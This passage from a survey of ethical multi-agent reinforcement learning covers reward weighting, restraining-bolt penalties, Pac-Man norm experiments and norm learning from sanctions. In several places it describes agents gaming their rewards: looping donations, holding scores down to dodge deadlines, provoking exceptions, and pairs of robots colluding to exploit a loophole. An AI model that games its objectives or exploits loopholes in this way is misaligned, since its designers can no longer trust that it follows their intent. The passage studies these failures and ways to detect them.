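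This definition gives ethics strict priority, since no amount of saved time can make up for an ethical shortfall. A weighted sum normally allows that trade-off, but the theorem behind the method shows when such a sum can lead agents to the same behaviour as strict priority.

### Why a large enough weight works

The theorem applies to games with finitely many states and actions. It assumes that each agent has a policy that, whatever the others do, earns the best possible ethical reward and the most of the agent's own reward of any ethical policy. If so, some weight makes these policies dominant in the game with the combined reward. Each agent can then learn its policy without predicting anyone else's.

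A policy that does worse ethically falls short in some situation by an amount S of ethical reward, while gaining at most G of the agent's own reward. If ethical reward has weight w, the policy's net advantage there is at most G − wS, which is negative once w exceeds G/S. It is enough to check the policies that always choose the same action in the same state, and an agent has only finitely many of these, so there is a largest ratio G/S. Any weight above it makes every less ethical policy worse overall in at least one situation. The remaining policies have equal ethical rewards, so the agent chooses among them by its own reward.

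This assumption is hard to satisfy. In this method the ethical reward depends only on the state and the agent's own action, so it cannot directly express a norm such as "at least one robot yields" or a limit on the prices that two sellers charge together. Even where each agent's duties are separate, designers have to show that one policy is ethically best whatever the other agents do, and the researchers had no general test for this in 2023.

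### Two thresholds on the pavement

The pavement robots meet the assumption. Suppose each push earns an ethical reward of −1 and yielding earns 0. Yielding is then ethically best whatever the other robot does. The combined rewards are as follows.

| | Robot B yields | Robot B pushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot A yields** | A −2, B −2 | A −5, B −w |
| **Robot A pushes** | A −w, B −5 | A −1 − w, B −1 − w |

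The weight w acts like the complaints from passers-by, with the same thresholds, except that a designer sets the penalty. Mutual yielding is an equilibrium when w is above 2, but mutual pushing remains one until w reaches 4. Yielding is dominant only when w is above 4.

The 2023 procedure for calculating the weight would not find the higher threshold. It first computes the best-ethical equilibrium. Then, for each agent, it keeps the others on their ethical policies and finds the smallest weight at which that agent also does best by being ethical. It applies the largest of these weights to every agent, which on the pavement is just above 2.

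The researchers rule out this mistake with the condition that any weight sufficient to make the ethical policies an equilibrium must also make them dominant. The condition is meant for cases where a few agents can do all that is needed. If a child is drowning in a shallow pond, a passer-by has the most reason to keep walking when someone else is already wading in, so a weight large enough to make the passer-by help then is large enough in every case. On the pavement, however, a robot needs the strongest incentive to yield when the other pushes, because it then gives up 4 in reward by yielding, compared with 2 when the other yields.

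A weight close to the minimum also makes good behaviour fragile. At a weight of 2.1, a robot should yield only if it is at least 95% sure that the other will, compared with 5% at a weight of 3.9. If every delay matters twice as much during the rush hour, the thresholds double to 4 and 8, and a weight of 4.5 no longer makes yielding dominant. The theorem guarantees that a sufficient weight exists for the game the designers wrote down, so they need a margin in case the street differs from it.

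### Apples and a donation box

The team tested the method in a version of the gathering game, in which agents collect apples that grow back over time. In the 2023 experiment, two agents shared a grid of 12 cells, and each needed 10 apples to survive. When both reached for the same apple, the more efficient agent got it. Either agent could put apples in a shared donation box or take them out. Giving away a surplus apple earned an ethical reward of 0.7, and taking an apple from the box without needing it brought a penalty of 1.

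Without the ethical reward, the weaker agent failed to survive in 60% of simulations. The team tried boxes that held 1, 5 and 15 apples, and the procedure gave weights of 2.2, 2.6 and 1.9 respectively. With these weights, both agents survived in all 50 simulations for each box. The stronger agent gathered what it needed, donated its surplus until the box was full, and then gathered more for itself.

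The exact procedure becomes impractical in larger games, so Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025) replaced its calculations with neural networks in *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments*. They placed five agents on a 16-by-32 grid. Each agent needed 15 apples and saw only a 9-by-9 area. Agents 3 and 5 were efficient gatherers, while the other three often lost the apples they reached for.

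The approximate version trains the agents with a weight of 10, to obtain a reference for ethical behaviour, and again with a weight of 0. It then looks for the weight at which each agent would be equally well off under either arrangement. Agent 5 had an own return (its total own reward) of −164.65 and an ethical return of 15.33 in the reference, compared with −125.33 and −0.28 at a weight of 0. The two arrangements are equally good for it when

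−164.65 + 15.33w = −125.33 − 0.28w,

which gives a w of about 2.5. The same calculation gives about 2.1 for agent 3. The other three agents already earned more of their own reward under the ethical arrangement, because they received the donations. The team took agent 5's figure, the largest, added a small margin to reach 2.6, and trained the agents once more.

| Weight in training | Agent 3, own and ethical return | Agent 5, own and ethical return | Simulations in which all five survive |
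|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −92.82 and −0.53 | −125.33 and −0.28 | 0% |
| 2.6 | −124.56 and 20.93 | −138.02 and 15.95 | 100% |
| 10 | −137.98 and 20.92 | −164.65 and 15.33 | 100% |

At a weight of 2.6, the agents committed no unethical acts in 1,000 simulations of 500 steps each. If the simulations are independent, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of further simulations of these agents in this game would contain such an act. A weight of 10 brought no more ethical behaviour than 2.6 and left both donors worse off, which supports the team's preference for a small weight. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues add that large weights can make neural network training unstable, and that rewarding agents may cost money in practice.

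The approximate version loses the guarantee, however. A sufficient weight may still exist, but deep learning may not find the equilibrium at that weight, and the weight is calculated from policies that may be poor. The calculation also compares a world where everybody is ethical with one where everybody is selfish, whereas an equilibrium depends on what one agent gains by changing alone. On the pavement, this comparison gives a weight of 1, at which pushing is still dominant. The algorithm would then raise the weight in small steps until the retrained robots yielded. It might stop anywhere between 2 and 4, where mutual pushing is still stable, depending on which equilibrium the training reached.

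A companion paper, *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025), uses a different search for the weight. It starts with a range from 0 to 10, trains agents at the midpoint, keeps whichever half must contain the smallest sufficient weight, and repeats until the range is narrow enough. With two efficient agents out of five, the search gave a weight of 2.5, and with four out of five, about 1.72. The team checked these weights by training new agents with a different algorithm, in which each agent learned independently. All five agents survived in 100% and 98% of simulations respectively, compared with 10% and 66% without the ethical reward. Each search took six training runs, plus one for the reference policy, which is practical for an apple-gathering game but might not be for a driving simulator.

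### Compromises that no weight selects

Ethical embedding aims for full compliance. Designers who want something in between may find that no weight produces it. Suppose a delivery robot can take one of three routes each day:

- The busy street saves 10 minutes and involves 10 pushes.
- The back lane saves 3 minutes and involves 4 pushes.
- The quiet street saves no time and involves no pushes.

With a penalty of w minutes per push, the busy street scores 10 − 10w, the back lane 3 − 4w and the quiet street 0. The back lane beats the quiet street only if w is below 0.75, and beats the busy street only if w is above about 1.17. No weight satisfies both conditions, so a robot trained on the weighted sum will never choose the back lane. An operator might still have good reason to want that route, for instance if the city allows at most five pushes a day.

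*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that if policies may choose at random, weighted sums can find every policy that no other beats on all counts, which qualifies the usual statement that they miss some compromises. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this is because the achievable averages then form a convex set. A robot that took the busy street on 40% of days and the quiet street on the rest would save 4 minutes and push past 4 people a day on average. That beats the back lane on average, so by that measure the back lane was never an efficient compromise. But on each day on the busy street, the robot would push past ten people, twice what the city allows.

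The weighted sum's main weakness is that it ignores how breaches are spread across episodes. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, studied this with a single agent in Craftax, a survival game in which killing harmless animals is an easy way to get food. They compared a weighted sum and a Lagrange multiplier with a reward that gives credit for the game score only while an episode contains no more than one killing.

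| Training method | Average score | Episodes with more than one killing | Average killings in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of one killing in each episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrange multiplier, average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The weighted sum appears to do much worse than the other two methods, but part of the difference comes from a lenient weight, since its agent scored slightly higher and killed nearly twice as often overall. The multiplier's agent was closer to the agent with a limit in each episode on both score and total kills, and the gap between those two was small. The gap was much larger in a second task, where the agent could harvest only a limited amount of wood. There the multiplier's agent exceeded one violation in 55% of episodes, compared with 10% for the agent with a limit in each episode.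 That result is less certain because one of the training runs collapsed.

When Singh and colleagues made the weight heavy enough, killings almost disappeared, but the score fell by about 16%. The other methods lost about as much when they achieved near-perfect compliance. A heavy weight is therefore a reasonable choice for a norm that agents should never break, but a poor one for a norm that allows a fixed number of breaches per person or per day.

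Other formulas, such as Chebyshev scalarisation, can reach some of the compromises that weighted sums miss. Chebyshev scalarisation judges a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal result. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), it did better than the weighted sum in one experiment and worse in another, and suitable weights were difficult to find for both methods.

### When the ethical reward is wrong

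The theorem takes the ethical reward as given. If the designers get that reward wrong, a large weight makes matters worse, because the agents will prioritize the flawed reward over everything else.

The donation box shows how easily this can happen. An agent with enough apples could take one from the box and put it back. It would lose 1 for taking the apple and earn 0.7 for donating it, so each round trip would lose it 0.3 in ethical reward, while the effects on its own reward would roughly cancel out. If donating earned 2.34, the agent would gain 1.34 per round trip and could spend the whole season moving one apple in and out of the box. According to the 2023 analysis, a donation reward of 2.34 would produce the same equilibria as 0.7, but this seems to overlook the loop.

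In the companion paper's results for the game with only one weak gatherer, the four efficient agents earned slightly more ethical reward in the final environment than in the reference, averaging 7.34 each compared with 7.05. But the weak agent's return fell from −7.93 to −18.10, because the efficient agents had learned to gather faster and left less for it to find. The ethical reward counted donations, so it did not reflect that the agent most in need of help was doing worse.

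Designers also usually care about more than one value. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, extend the method to several values for a single agent. Their example is a self-driving car with the values of safety, comfort and achievement (the car's own goal). The car learns to behave differently depending on how the designers rank these values. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) explains that the method assumes a complete ranking, in which a higher value always takes precedence over a lower one. People who agree that safety comes first may still disagree about how to rank the other values.

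Designers do not have to write every ethical reward as a fixed number. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes AJAR, a system in which judging agents use argumentation to assess a learner's actions against moral values. This could make the reasons for a reward easier to inspect, but someone still has to supply the arguments.

### Changing the environment instead of the agents

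Designers could instead keep the two rewards separate and give each agent a learning algorithm that prioritizes the ethical reward. The team tried this in the 2023 gathering game, and both agents survived, although the efficient one had about five fewer apples than under the weighted reward. When the same algorithm prioritized the agents' own rewards, only the efficient agent survived.

That second result is the main argument for changing the environment. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues point out that other people may use the environment to train agents, with algorithms and priorities its designer does not know. A developer can make an agent disregard an ethical reward that arrives separately. When both rewards are combined into a single number that is highest for ethical behaviour, even a developer who cares only about maximising reward has a reason to train an ethical agent. Rodriguez-Soto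 and colleagues call this a structural solution because it changes the rules of the game, whereas a motivational solution relies on agents that are not wholly selfish.

The argument is convincing as long as the designer controls the reward. In a simulation, the environment sends the agent its reward, but a delivery robot on a real pavement receives no such signal when it pushes past somebody. The robot's developer calculates the reward in its own training software and can delete the ethical term. Publishing a well-designed training environment would help developers who want their robots to behave well, but it would not bind the others.

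An outsider can change the incentives only by changing something the developer already cares about, usually money. A city could charge companies for each push. It would have to find out how much a second of delay is worth to them, and companies would have a reason to understate this to keep the charge low. The city would also have to detect the pushes. If cameras caught only one in ten, the charge in the pavement example would have to exceed 40 instead of 4 to make yielding dominant, and robots might learn to push where there were no cameras. Paying companies for good deeds would be even riskier because companies could stage the deeds, much as an agent could move one apple in and out of the box.

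This is more practical where one body already sets the terms for every agent. A warehouse operator can decide what each machine's reward contains, and the team on Interstate 24 wrote one reward for all the speed-limit controllers. An online marketplace cannot rewrite its sellers' pricing agents, but it can change its fees or how prominently it displays the sellers' goods. But these bodies have their own interests. A marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale may not want lower prices, so customers would need a regulator to check what behaviour its rules reward.

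A charge also lets a company break the norm whenever doing so is worth the price. That may be acceptable for a delay of a few seconds, especially if the money goes towards wider pavements. But a city should completely prohibit knocking people over, and enforce the ban with the power to take the robots off the street.

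## Norms as logical rules with penalties

The ethical rewards in the previous section depend on an agent's current state and action. Many norms also depend on what happened earlier, such as who reached the narrow stretch first or whether the robot has already pushed past somebody. A normative restraining bolt handles these norms by giving the agent a small memory of past events and penalizing each breach.

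### From a rule to a penalty

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) takes its name from the devices that keep droids obedient in *Star Wars* and proposes an equivalent for learning agents. An authority writes rules for how events should unfold, and the agent earns extra reward when they do. The authority need not observe the same things as the agent. In one example, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party, and the authority wants every guest to receive exactly one of each and no minor to receive alcohol. The bolt has a record of each guest's age and what they have had, but the robot doesn't. The bolt gives the robot only the rewards and a signal of how far each rule has progressed. This can work only if something the robot observes, such as each guest's location, is linked to what the bolt observes.

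Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, reversed the incentive in 2024, so that the agent pays for breaches instead of earning rewards for compliance. Their method has three steps:

1. Engineers write the condition under which the agent breaks the norm, using temporal logic.
2. A program turns this formula into an automaton, which has a few internal states and moves between them as events occur.
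3. During training, the agent observes the automaton's state along with its surroundings, and loses a fixed amount of reward whenever the automaton registers a breach.

In the formulas below, ◇A means that A is true at some point, A U B means that A stays true until B becomes true, ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". Two rules for the pavement robots could be:

- **Give way.** Once a pedestrian arrives, the robot stays stopped until the pedestrian has passed. The robot breaks the rule if ◇(arrives ∧ (¬passed U ¬stopped)).
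- **Report a push.** If the robot pushes past someone, it alerts its operator before completing the delivery. The robot breaks the rule if ◇(push ∧ (¬alert U delivered)).

Reporting a push is a contrary-to-duty obligation because it arises only after an agent breaches the duty to give way. Suppose the penalty is 5 for a push, enough to make yielding the dominant strategy, and 20 for failing to report a push.

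| Step | What happens | Memory for "give way" | Memory for "report" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The pavement is clear and the robot drives | Free to go | Nothing owed | 0 |
| 2 | A pedestrian arrives and the robot stops | Must wait | Nothing owed | 0 |
| 3 | The robot pushes forward | Must wait | Alert owed | 5 |
| 4 | The robot stops and the pedestrian passes | Free to go | Alert owed | 0 |
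| 5 | The pavement is clear and the robot drives | Free to go | Alert owed | 0 |
| 6 | The robot delivers without sending an alert | Free to go | Nothing owed | 20 |

The street looks the same at steps 1 and 5, but the robot must give an alert only at step 5. It can learn to act differently at these two steps only if it observes the automaton's state. The automaton's memory also keeps the duty to wait in force if a parked van briefly hides the pedestrian.

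An ordinary automaton for such a formula would stay in its final state after the first breach. The robot would then be penalized at every later step whatever it did, so it would have no incentive to improve. The bolt therefore resets the automaton after a breach. For a duty that lasts for a period, such as giving way, the automaton returns to its state before the breach, so each further step of pushing adds another penalty of 5. For other duties, it returns to its initial state.

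Each rule needs its own penalty. If engineers combined the rules into a single requirement, "never push, and report any push", the first push would break it permanently, so reporting would no longer matter. With separate penalties, a robot that has pushed once receives a penalty of 5 if it reports the push and 25 if it does not.

Neufeld and colleagues tested this in a game where a merchant gathers wood and ore to sell at a market, while bandits attack in dangerous areas. The merchant lost 5 for entering such an area and 120 for not handing over its goods when attacked. When it had to cross one dangerous area, it gave up its goods. It then avoided a second, although the route through it offered more to sell. Without the reset, the merchant would have had no reason to avoid the second area.

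The bolt handles a permission by offsetting the penalty with an equal reward. For example, if a pedestrian waves the robot through, the robot loses 5 for the push and gets 5 back. The two amounts have to stay equal. If an engineer cut the penalty to 3 but left the reward at 5, the robot would gain 2 each time someone waved it through, and it might learn to loiter near friendly people.

This approach depends on labels such as "arrives" and "push" being correct. If a camera system misclassifies a pedestrian as a signpost, it will not register a breach, even if the formula is carefully written.

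### Why rewarding compliance fails

A conditional rule counts as satisfied whenever its condition is not met. AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025), where MORL stands for multi-objective reinforcement learning, gives the example of a rule that vehicles must stop if pedestrians are at a crossing. A car on an empty road satisfies this rule at every step. If designers reward the car for each step at which the rule holds, it can collect more reward by prolonging its journey.

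Suppose the robot receives a reward of 10 for a delivery that takes 20 steps, and 1 more for every step at which it satisfies the rule. If it never breaks the rule, it earns 30 by delivering promptly, but 60 by idling on an empty street until the 60-step limit. If the designers penalise breaches instead, it earns 10 for delivering and nothing for idling.

A smaller reward for compliance would stop the dawdling, but it might be too small to prevent breaches. The 2024 paper gives a case in which no reward is the right size. The merchant earns 50 for each resource it collects and 100 for each one it sells, and a rule forbids taking wood. It earns r for every step at which it satisfies the rule, and the discount factor is 0.9. It can follow one of three plans:

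- **Obey.** It collects and sells only ore, which takes 10 steps.
- **Take the wood.** It also collects and sells wood, and loses r once, at the step where it breaks the rule.
- **Stay put.** It remains in a dangerous area for 15 steps, trying in vain to escape, and then loses 50.

Obeying beats taking the wood only if r is above 50 + 100 × 0.9⁶, or about 103.1. Obeying beats staying put only if r is below about 60.0, because the merchant that stays put collects r for five more steps. No value of r meets both conditions.

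With a penalty for breaches, obeying is still better than taking the wood only if the penalty is above 103.1. Staying put now earns nothing and still loses 50 at the end, so any penalty above 103.1 makes obeying the best of the three plans.

Designers could also make the compliance reward work by changing the discount factor. At 0.5, any r between about 52 and 6,660 would work. But a sale 10 steps away would then count for only 0.1% of its value, so the merchant would have little incentive to reach the market.

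Penalties do not remove every reason to idle. In a later version of the game, the only route to the market crossed a dangerous area. A merchant trained with only a ban on entering such areas circled near its home until time ran out. Idling was the only way to comply, so the designers had to decide whether something else mattered more than the ban.

### Ranking norms and switching them off

*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) introduced ordered bolts to settle such conflicts. The agent learns a separate estimate of future breaches for each norm, as well as an estimate of ordinary reward. A policy is maximally compliant if no other policy does better on any norm from any state. The paper's first theorem is that such a policy minimises the discounted count of breaches of every norm.

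This follows almost directly from the definition, which discounts later breaches. With a discount factor of 0.9, two breaches 10 steps from now count as 0.70 of a breach, so the agent would choose them over a single breach now. Minimising the discounted count can therefore lead the agent to push past more people later instead of fewer people now.

A maximally compliant policy exists if, in every state, at least one action is best for all the norms at once. Conflicting norms do not meet this condition. If a robot must stay still for a pedestrian and also clear the way for an ambulance crew, no action is best for both norms.

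Designers can then rank the norms. The agent considers only the policies with the lowest count for the top norm, narrows those by the second norm, and so on, considering its ordinary reward last. Neufeld and colleagues prove that some policy always satisfies such a ranking. They also extend the method for finding minimum weights in ethical embedding to calculate penalties under which an agent that learns the best policy will satisfy the ranking.

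In their test, the merchant's top norm was to reach the market by sunset, and the second was to avoid dangerous areas. It crossed the one dangerous area it could not avoid and went round another, even though crossing it would have brought in more resources. The calculated penalties were 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, so a regulator who ranked the norms by penalty would get their order of importance backwards. The penalty for missing the deadline was presumably smaller because the merchant already had a reason to reach the market, where it sells its goods.

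For the earlier rules about bandits, the calculated penalties were 2.9 and 67.7, so the hand-picked penalties of 5 and 120 were about 1.7 times as large as necessary. But calculating the penalties for the sunset test took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory, for two norms on a small map. The computation required can grow exponentially with the number of states, and each added automaton multiplies that number.

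Because each norm has its own estimate, an operator can suspend a norm without retraining the agent. The agent leaves that estimate out when it compares actions. In one test, a ban on taking wood applied from the start, and permission to take one load came into force after 15 steps. The merchant passed the first tree, took wood from the second and then obeyed the ban. A city could use this to suspend the duty to give way on a street closed to pedestrians overnight. But the estimates hold for an agent that keeps behaving as it did in training, so after a large change in the norms its behaviour may be far from optimal.

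### Learning to comply in Pac-Man

In 2026 Neufeld and colleagues replaced the tables of estimates with neural networks and moved to *Pac-Man*. Their maze had 55 food pellets, two ghosts and two pellets that make ghosts edible. Eating a ghost earned 200 points. The team used two common learning algorithms: DQN, which estimates the value of each action, and PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. For each result they trained 20 policies and ran each for 10,000 games.

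| Norm | DQN, breaches per game without and with penalties | PPO, breaches per game without and with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Eat no ghosts | 3.71 and 0.009 | 3.64 and 0.005 |
| Eat no orange ghosts, though blue ones are allowed | 1.85 and 0.053 | 1.82 and 0.024 |
| Eat a ghost before scoring 100 points | 0.65 and 0.12 | 0.73 and 0.056 |

Under the ban on eating ghosts, DQN's average score fell from 1,490 to 869, but its win rate rose from 84% to 93%. The ghosts it no longer ate had been worth about 740 points a game, which more than accounts for the drop of 621. The second norm worked less well for PPO than it appears from the table, because PPO also ate far fewer of the blue ghosts it was allowed to eat, 0.73 per game instead of 1.82. It probably had trouble telling the colours apart.

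Deep learners taught explicit norms by two other methods broke the ban on eating ghosts 0.06 and 0.19 times per game. Both methods need an abstract model of the game, whereas the bolt needs only the formulas and labels. The bolt did about as well as these methods on the norm about orange ghosts. Unlike a shield, it cannot block an action, so its low breach rates result from training and are not guaranteed. An operator can stop applying penalties after release but has to keep the automata running, because the trained policy takes their states as input.

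The hardest tests combined the duty to eat a ghost before scoring 100 with a lower-ranked ban on eating any, so the best response was to eat exactly one. PPO missed the deadline in about 4% of games and ate 1.03 ghosts per game. DQN missed it in 41%, ate 0.09 ghosts per game and won 18% of its games. In at least half of its games, DQN neither ate a ghost nor missed the deadline, so its score must have stayed below 100. Ghosts may have caught it early, or it may have learned to hold its score down, but the automaton registered no breach in either case. The delivery robot's duty to report a push has the same weakness. The robot can put off the deadline by not delivering, so a deadline of one minute would be safer.

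The contrary-to-duty rule, which required Pac-Man to stand still for a turn after eating a ghost, was easier to learn. PPO broke it about three times in 1,000 games, and DQN never did.

Some agents learned from the screen image instead of prepared facts about the game. They broke the ban on eating ghosts only 0.0009 times per game, but training failed when the norms conflicted. The penalty for missing the deadline comes long after the moves that caused it, so it is hard to learn which moves to avoid. This is discouraging for delivery robots, which also have to work from cameras and would face many more norms.

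### When strict ranking leaves only the top norm

Calculating the penalties exactly was impractical for *Pac-Man*, so the team searched for them. They tried 100 combinations of penalties for each set of norms and trained five policies with each combination. The longest training runs took about five hours of processor time each, so the hardest sets took up to 2,500 hours.

A search needs a way to score the results. A strict ranking would have been a poor choice because, as with the car that stays parked to avoid collisions, it can sacrifice everything else for slightly less risk. The score used instead was

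average reward + Σ b^w(i) × compliance with norm i.

The reward is a share of the highest possible reward, and compliance is 1 when the agent never breaks the norm. More important norms have a larger w(i). The team set b to 10, and the score approaches a strict ranking as b grows.

Suppose a self-driving car has a top norm against collisions, with w = 2, and a lower norm against leaving passengers stranded, with w = 1. If it stays in the garage, it complies fully with the top norm, fails the lower one and earns no reward, so it scores b². If it drives, its compliance is 0.999 with the collision norm and 0.9 with the passenger norm, and it earns 0.8 of the possible reward, so it scores 0.999b² + 0.9b + 0.8. With b = 10, driving scores 109.7 and staying in the garage scores 100. Once b is above about 900, staying in the garage scores higher, so the car does not drive.

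The effect also appeared in *Pac-Man* when the duty to eat a ghost in time ranked above the ban on eating orange ones. Using a larger b to choose the penalties made the agent only slightly better at meeting the deadline, but it ate considerably more orange ghosts.

The softer ranking is better than one that keeps the car parked, but few people outside the team could say what b = 10 permits. A tolerance is easier to debate in public. Designers could treat all policies with a collision rate below an agreed figure as equally good on that norm, then choose among them by the next norm. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a 2026 doctoral thesis by Benoît Alcaraz, mentions a method of this kind that allows a margin at every step. These margins can add up over a long journey, so the agreed figure should cover the whole journey.

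### Keeping the letter of a norm

An agent can also respect every formula and still defeat the purpose of a norm, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, dog adoptions rose around the world, partly because dog owners were allowed out for walks. In an example from *Pac-Man*, the agent is allowed to eat an orange ghost only in self-defence, when it is next to one. Since eating ghosts earns points, the agent has a reason to move next to orange ghosts.

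If a robot on the pavement may go ahead once a pedestrian has stepped aside, it could learn to creep forward until people move. The automaton would register no breach, because the exception would apply by the time the robot passed. Alcaraz distinguishes this from reward hacking because the robot delivers the parcel as intended, though not in the way its designers expected.

The thesis proposes to detect norm avoidance by checking whether the agent caused the exception. During training, the agent learns to estimate how likely each action is to lead to an exception. It counts as responsible for an exception if it chooses an action that makes the exception more likely than another available action would. If it later acts against the norm under that exception, the method treats this as norm avoidance. The agent is free to use an exception with an outside cause, such as a fallen tree across the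 road.

The simplest version of the method gives the agent three aims, in order of priority: minimise outright breaches, minimise its use of exceptions for which it is responsible, and maximise reward. One refinement makes the agent prefer a fully compliant way of reaching its goal, if there is one. Another excuses an exception that the agent caused while properly pursuing a second goal.

Alcaraz tested the versions on six small cases. In one, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is late, so it can earn more by waiting at a stop for extra passengers and then speeding. An agent that only maximised reward behaved acceptably in one case. The simplest version did so in four, the version that prefers compliant routes in five, and the version with both refinements in all six. These cases are closer to worked examples than to a test, since each has only a few states and no randomness,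 and Alcaraz decided which behaviour was right. One verdict is debatable. An agent in an electricity network shares power with its neighbours, which leaves it short and so entitles it to buy extra power that it can store until prices rise. Alcaraz approves of this but accepts that others may not.

The definition of responsibility would be hard to apply on real streets, because estimates learned from experience are rarely exactly equal, and nearly every action would look slightly more likely to cause an exception than some alternative. Designers would need a margin here too. The method also checks only for exceptions, so it would not detect an agent that avoided a breach by never reaching the deadline.

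The thesis makes a good case for holding machines to a stricter standard than people. A law against adopting dogs for the wrong reason would be unfair to genuine dog lovers, and nobody could enforce it. A robot has no comparable right to use a loophole, and its designers can inspect the estimates it acts on.

### From one agent to several

All these experiments with restraining bolts and norm avoidance trained a single agent. The merchant was alone on its map, and Pac-Man's ghosts did not learn. The theorems about minimising breaches also assume that the environment's dynamics stay fixed. That assumption fails when several agents learn at once, and there may then be only equilibria instead of a single best policy.

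Hammond, Abate and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, adapted part of the approach to several agents. They combine a Markov game with one automaton for each rule, and the agents learn to maximise a weighted sum of the probabilities of satisfying the rules. They prove that the algorithm reaches either an equilibrium or the best result for the team, depending on the kind of policies the agents use. But the proof assumes that the agents share this weighted sum, and rival delivery companies do not. The method also counts a rule as either satisfied or not, so an agent that has irreparably broken a rule gains nothing by keeping to it afterwards. The bolt's running count of breaches suits norms better, but the bolt's guarantees apply only to a single agent.

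Rules can also help determine which equilibrium a group reaches. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chatterji and Acar (2024) give each agent logical rules that make unsafe actions less likely without ruling them out. If a robot would push 60% of the time, and under the rules pushing is 10% safe and yielding is fully safe, the chance of a push falls to 13%. In small games such as the stag hunt, where two hunters do best if they cooperate but each risks a loss by cooperating alone, the rules reduced violations and increased cooperation. Giving rules to only some of the agents could also improve the behaviour of the others.

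The pavement example suggests when this will happen. If complaints add a penalty of 3 for each push, a rule that makes robot A yield leads B to copy it. Without complaints, B keeps pushing and the rule only slows A down. A city that can fit bolts to only some robots therefore needs the others to have their own incentive to follow the same rule.

The memory needed also grows with the number of robots. The two pavement rules give one robot four combinations of automaton states, two robots 16, and ten robots more than a million. Some rules also require shared memory. For example, if either of two robots may report a push, A has to know whether B has already reported it. *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* (2025) uses similar automata, called reward machines, to track a team's progress through a task. Agents can learn separately from parts of a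 team's automaton only if the task divides suitably, and the paper relaxes this requirement by using knowledge of how events in the task depend on one another. Rival companies would also have to agree on the labels. If their cameras record different robots as arriving first, each robot may act as if it is the other's turn to wait.

Finally, agents could work together to avoid norms, a problem that Alcaraz leaves open. Suppose a city lets a robot push past a pedestrian when another robot is stuck behind it. Two robots might learn to travel in pairs and swap places on the way back. Because one robot creates the exception and the other uses it, both would pass a test of individual responsibility.

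## Norms learned from sanctions and from human behaviour

A restraining bolt can enforce only a norm that somebody has written down. Most of what people expect of one another on a pavement is unwritten, and they might disagree about the wording if they tried to write it down. Researchers have therefore tried to learn norms from evidence, such as the disapproval people show, what they do when following a norm puts them at a disadvantage, and recordings of their ordinary behaviour.

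### Learning to punish as the group does

In the system Vinitsky and colleagues built in 2021, each agent learns a classifier and a policy at the same time. The classifier is a neural network that takes the agent's view of another agent and estimates the probability that the group would punish that other agent. Each agent trains its own classifier on a public record of every chance to punish and whether anyone took it. It trains its policy on the ordinary rewards of the game plus an extra reward for punishing in line with the classifier.

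| Agent's choice | Classifier's estimate | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| Punish | At least 0.5 | +α |
| Punish | Below 0.5 | −β |
| Do not punish | Any | 0 |

In the main experiments β was twice α, so a misplaced punishment lowered the punisher's reward by twice as much as a well-placed one raised it. The table includes no reward for following a norm. Agents learn to follow norms because other agents' punishments lower their reward.

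The team used two games with several possible norms. In the first, agents ate berries of three colours and could replant a patch in another colour. A colour grew faster when it made up a larger share of the berries, so the group did best by growing only one. But half the agents got twice as much reward from red berries and the other half from green, and each agent did better by eating than by planting. In the second game, apples grew well only if the agents concentrated on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution.

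Groups with the classifier earned more total reward than groups without it in both games, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. In the berry game, one colour came to make up more than half of the berries on average. Agents with the classifier punished at least as much as those without it, and more in the cleaning game. Agents that departed from the group's emerging pattern became more likely targets.

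The classifier magnifies whatever pattern of punishment happens to arise early in training. This helps a group agree on a norm, but the norm may not be a good one. Some groups settled on planting blue berries, which no agent preferred, and then punished agents for planting anything else.

Three conditions mattered for success. The team had to stop training the classifier after 50 million steps, since otherwise the group's earnings rose quickly and then fell. This was possibly because, once punishment had suppressed a behaviour, the classifier received no more examples of it and stopped recognising it as something the group disapproved of. Public records of punishments also helped. Agents that learned only from punishments they had witnessed did better than agents without a classifier, but not as well as those with the full record. Finally, the agents changed colour according to their latest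 work, so the classifier could recognise an offender from a single image, whereas a delivery robot that pushed past somebody a minute ago looks like any other robot. Freezing the classifier would also be awkward on a real street, where customs change.

An institution can help a group choose a norm instead of leaving the choice to chance. *Normative Modules* (2024) points out that human societies have institutions that coordinate whom people punish, and builds language-model agents on that idea. In *Altared Environments*, Trivedi, Chandak and colleagues (2024) compare simple learners with and without such an institution. An institution could steer a group away from blue berries, but someone has to decide what it endorses.

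### An arbitrary rule as practice

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021), in *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, fixed the norm in advance and studied how agents learn to enforce and obey it. Groups of eight agents gathered berries worth 4 points each. One kind was poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it, an agent began to get only 1 point per berry. This delay made it hard to learn which kind was poisonous. Agents could also punish one another, which took 20 points from the punisher and 35 from the target.

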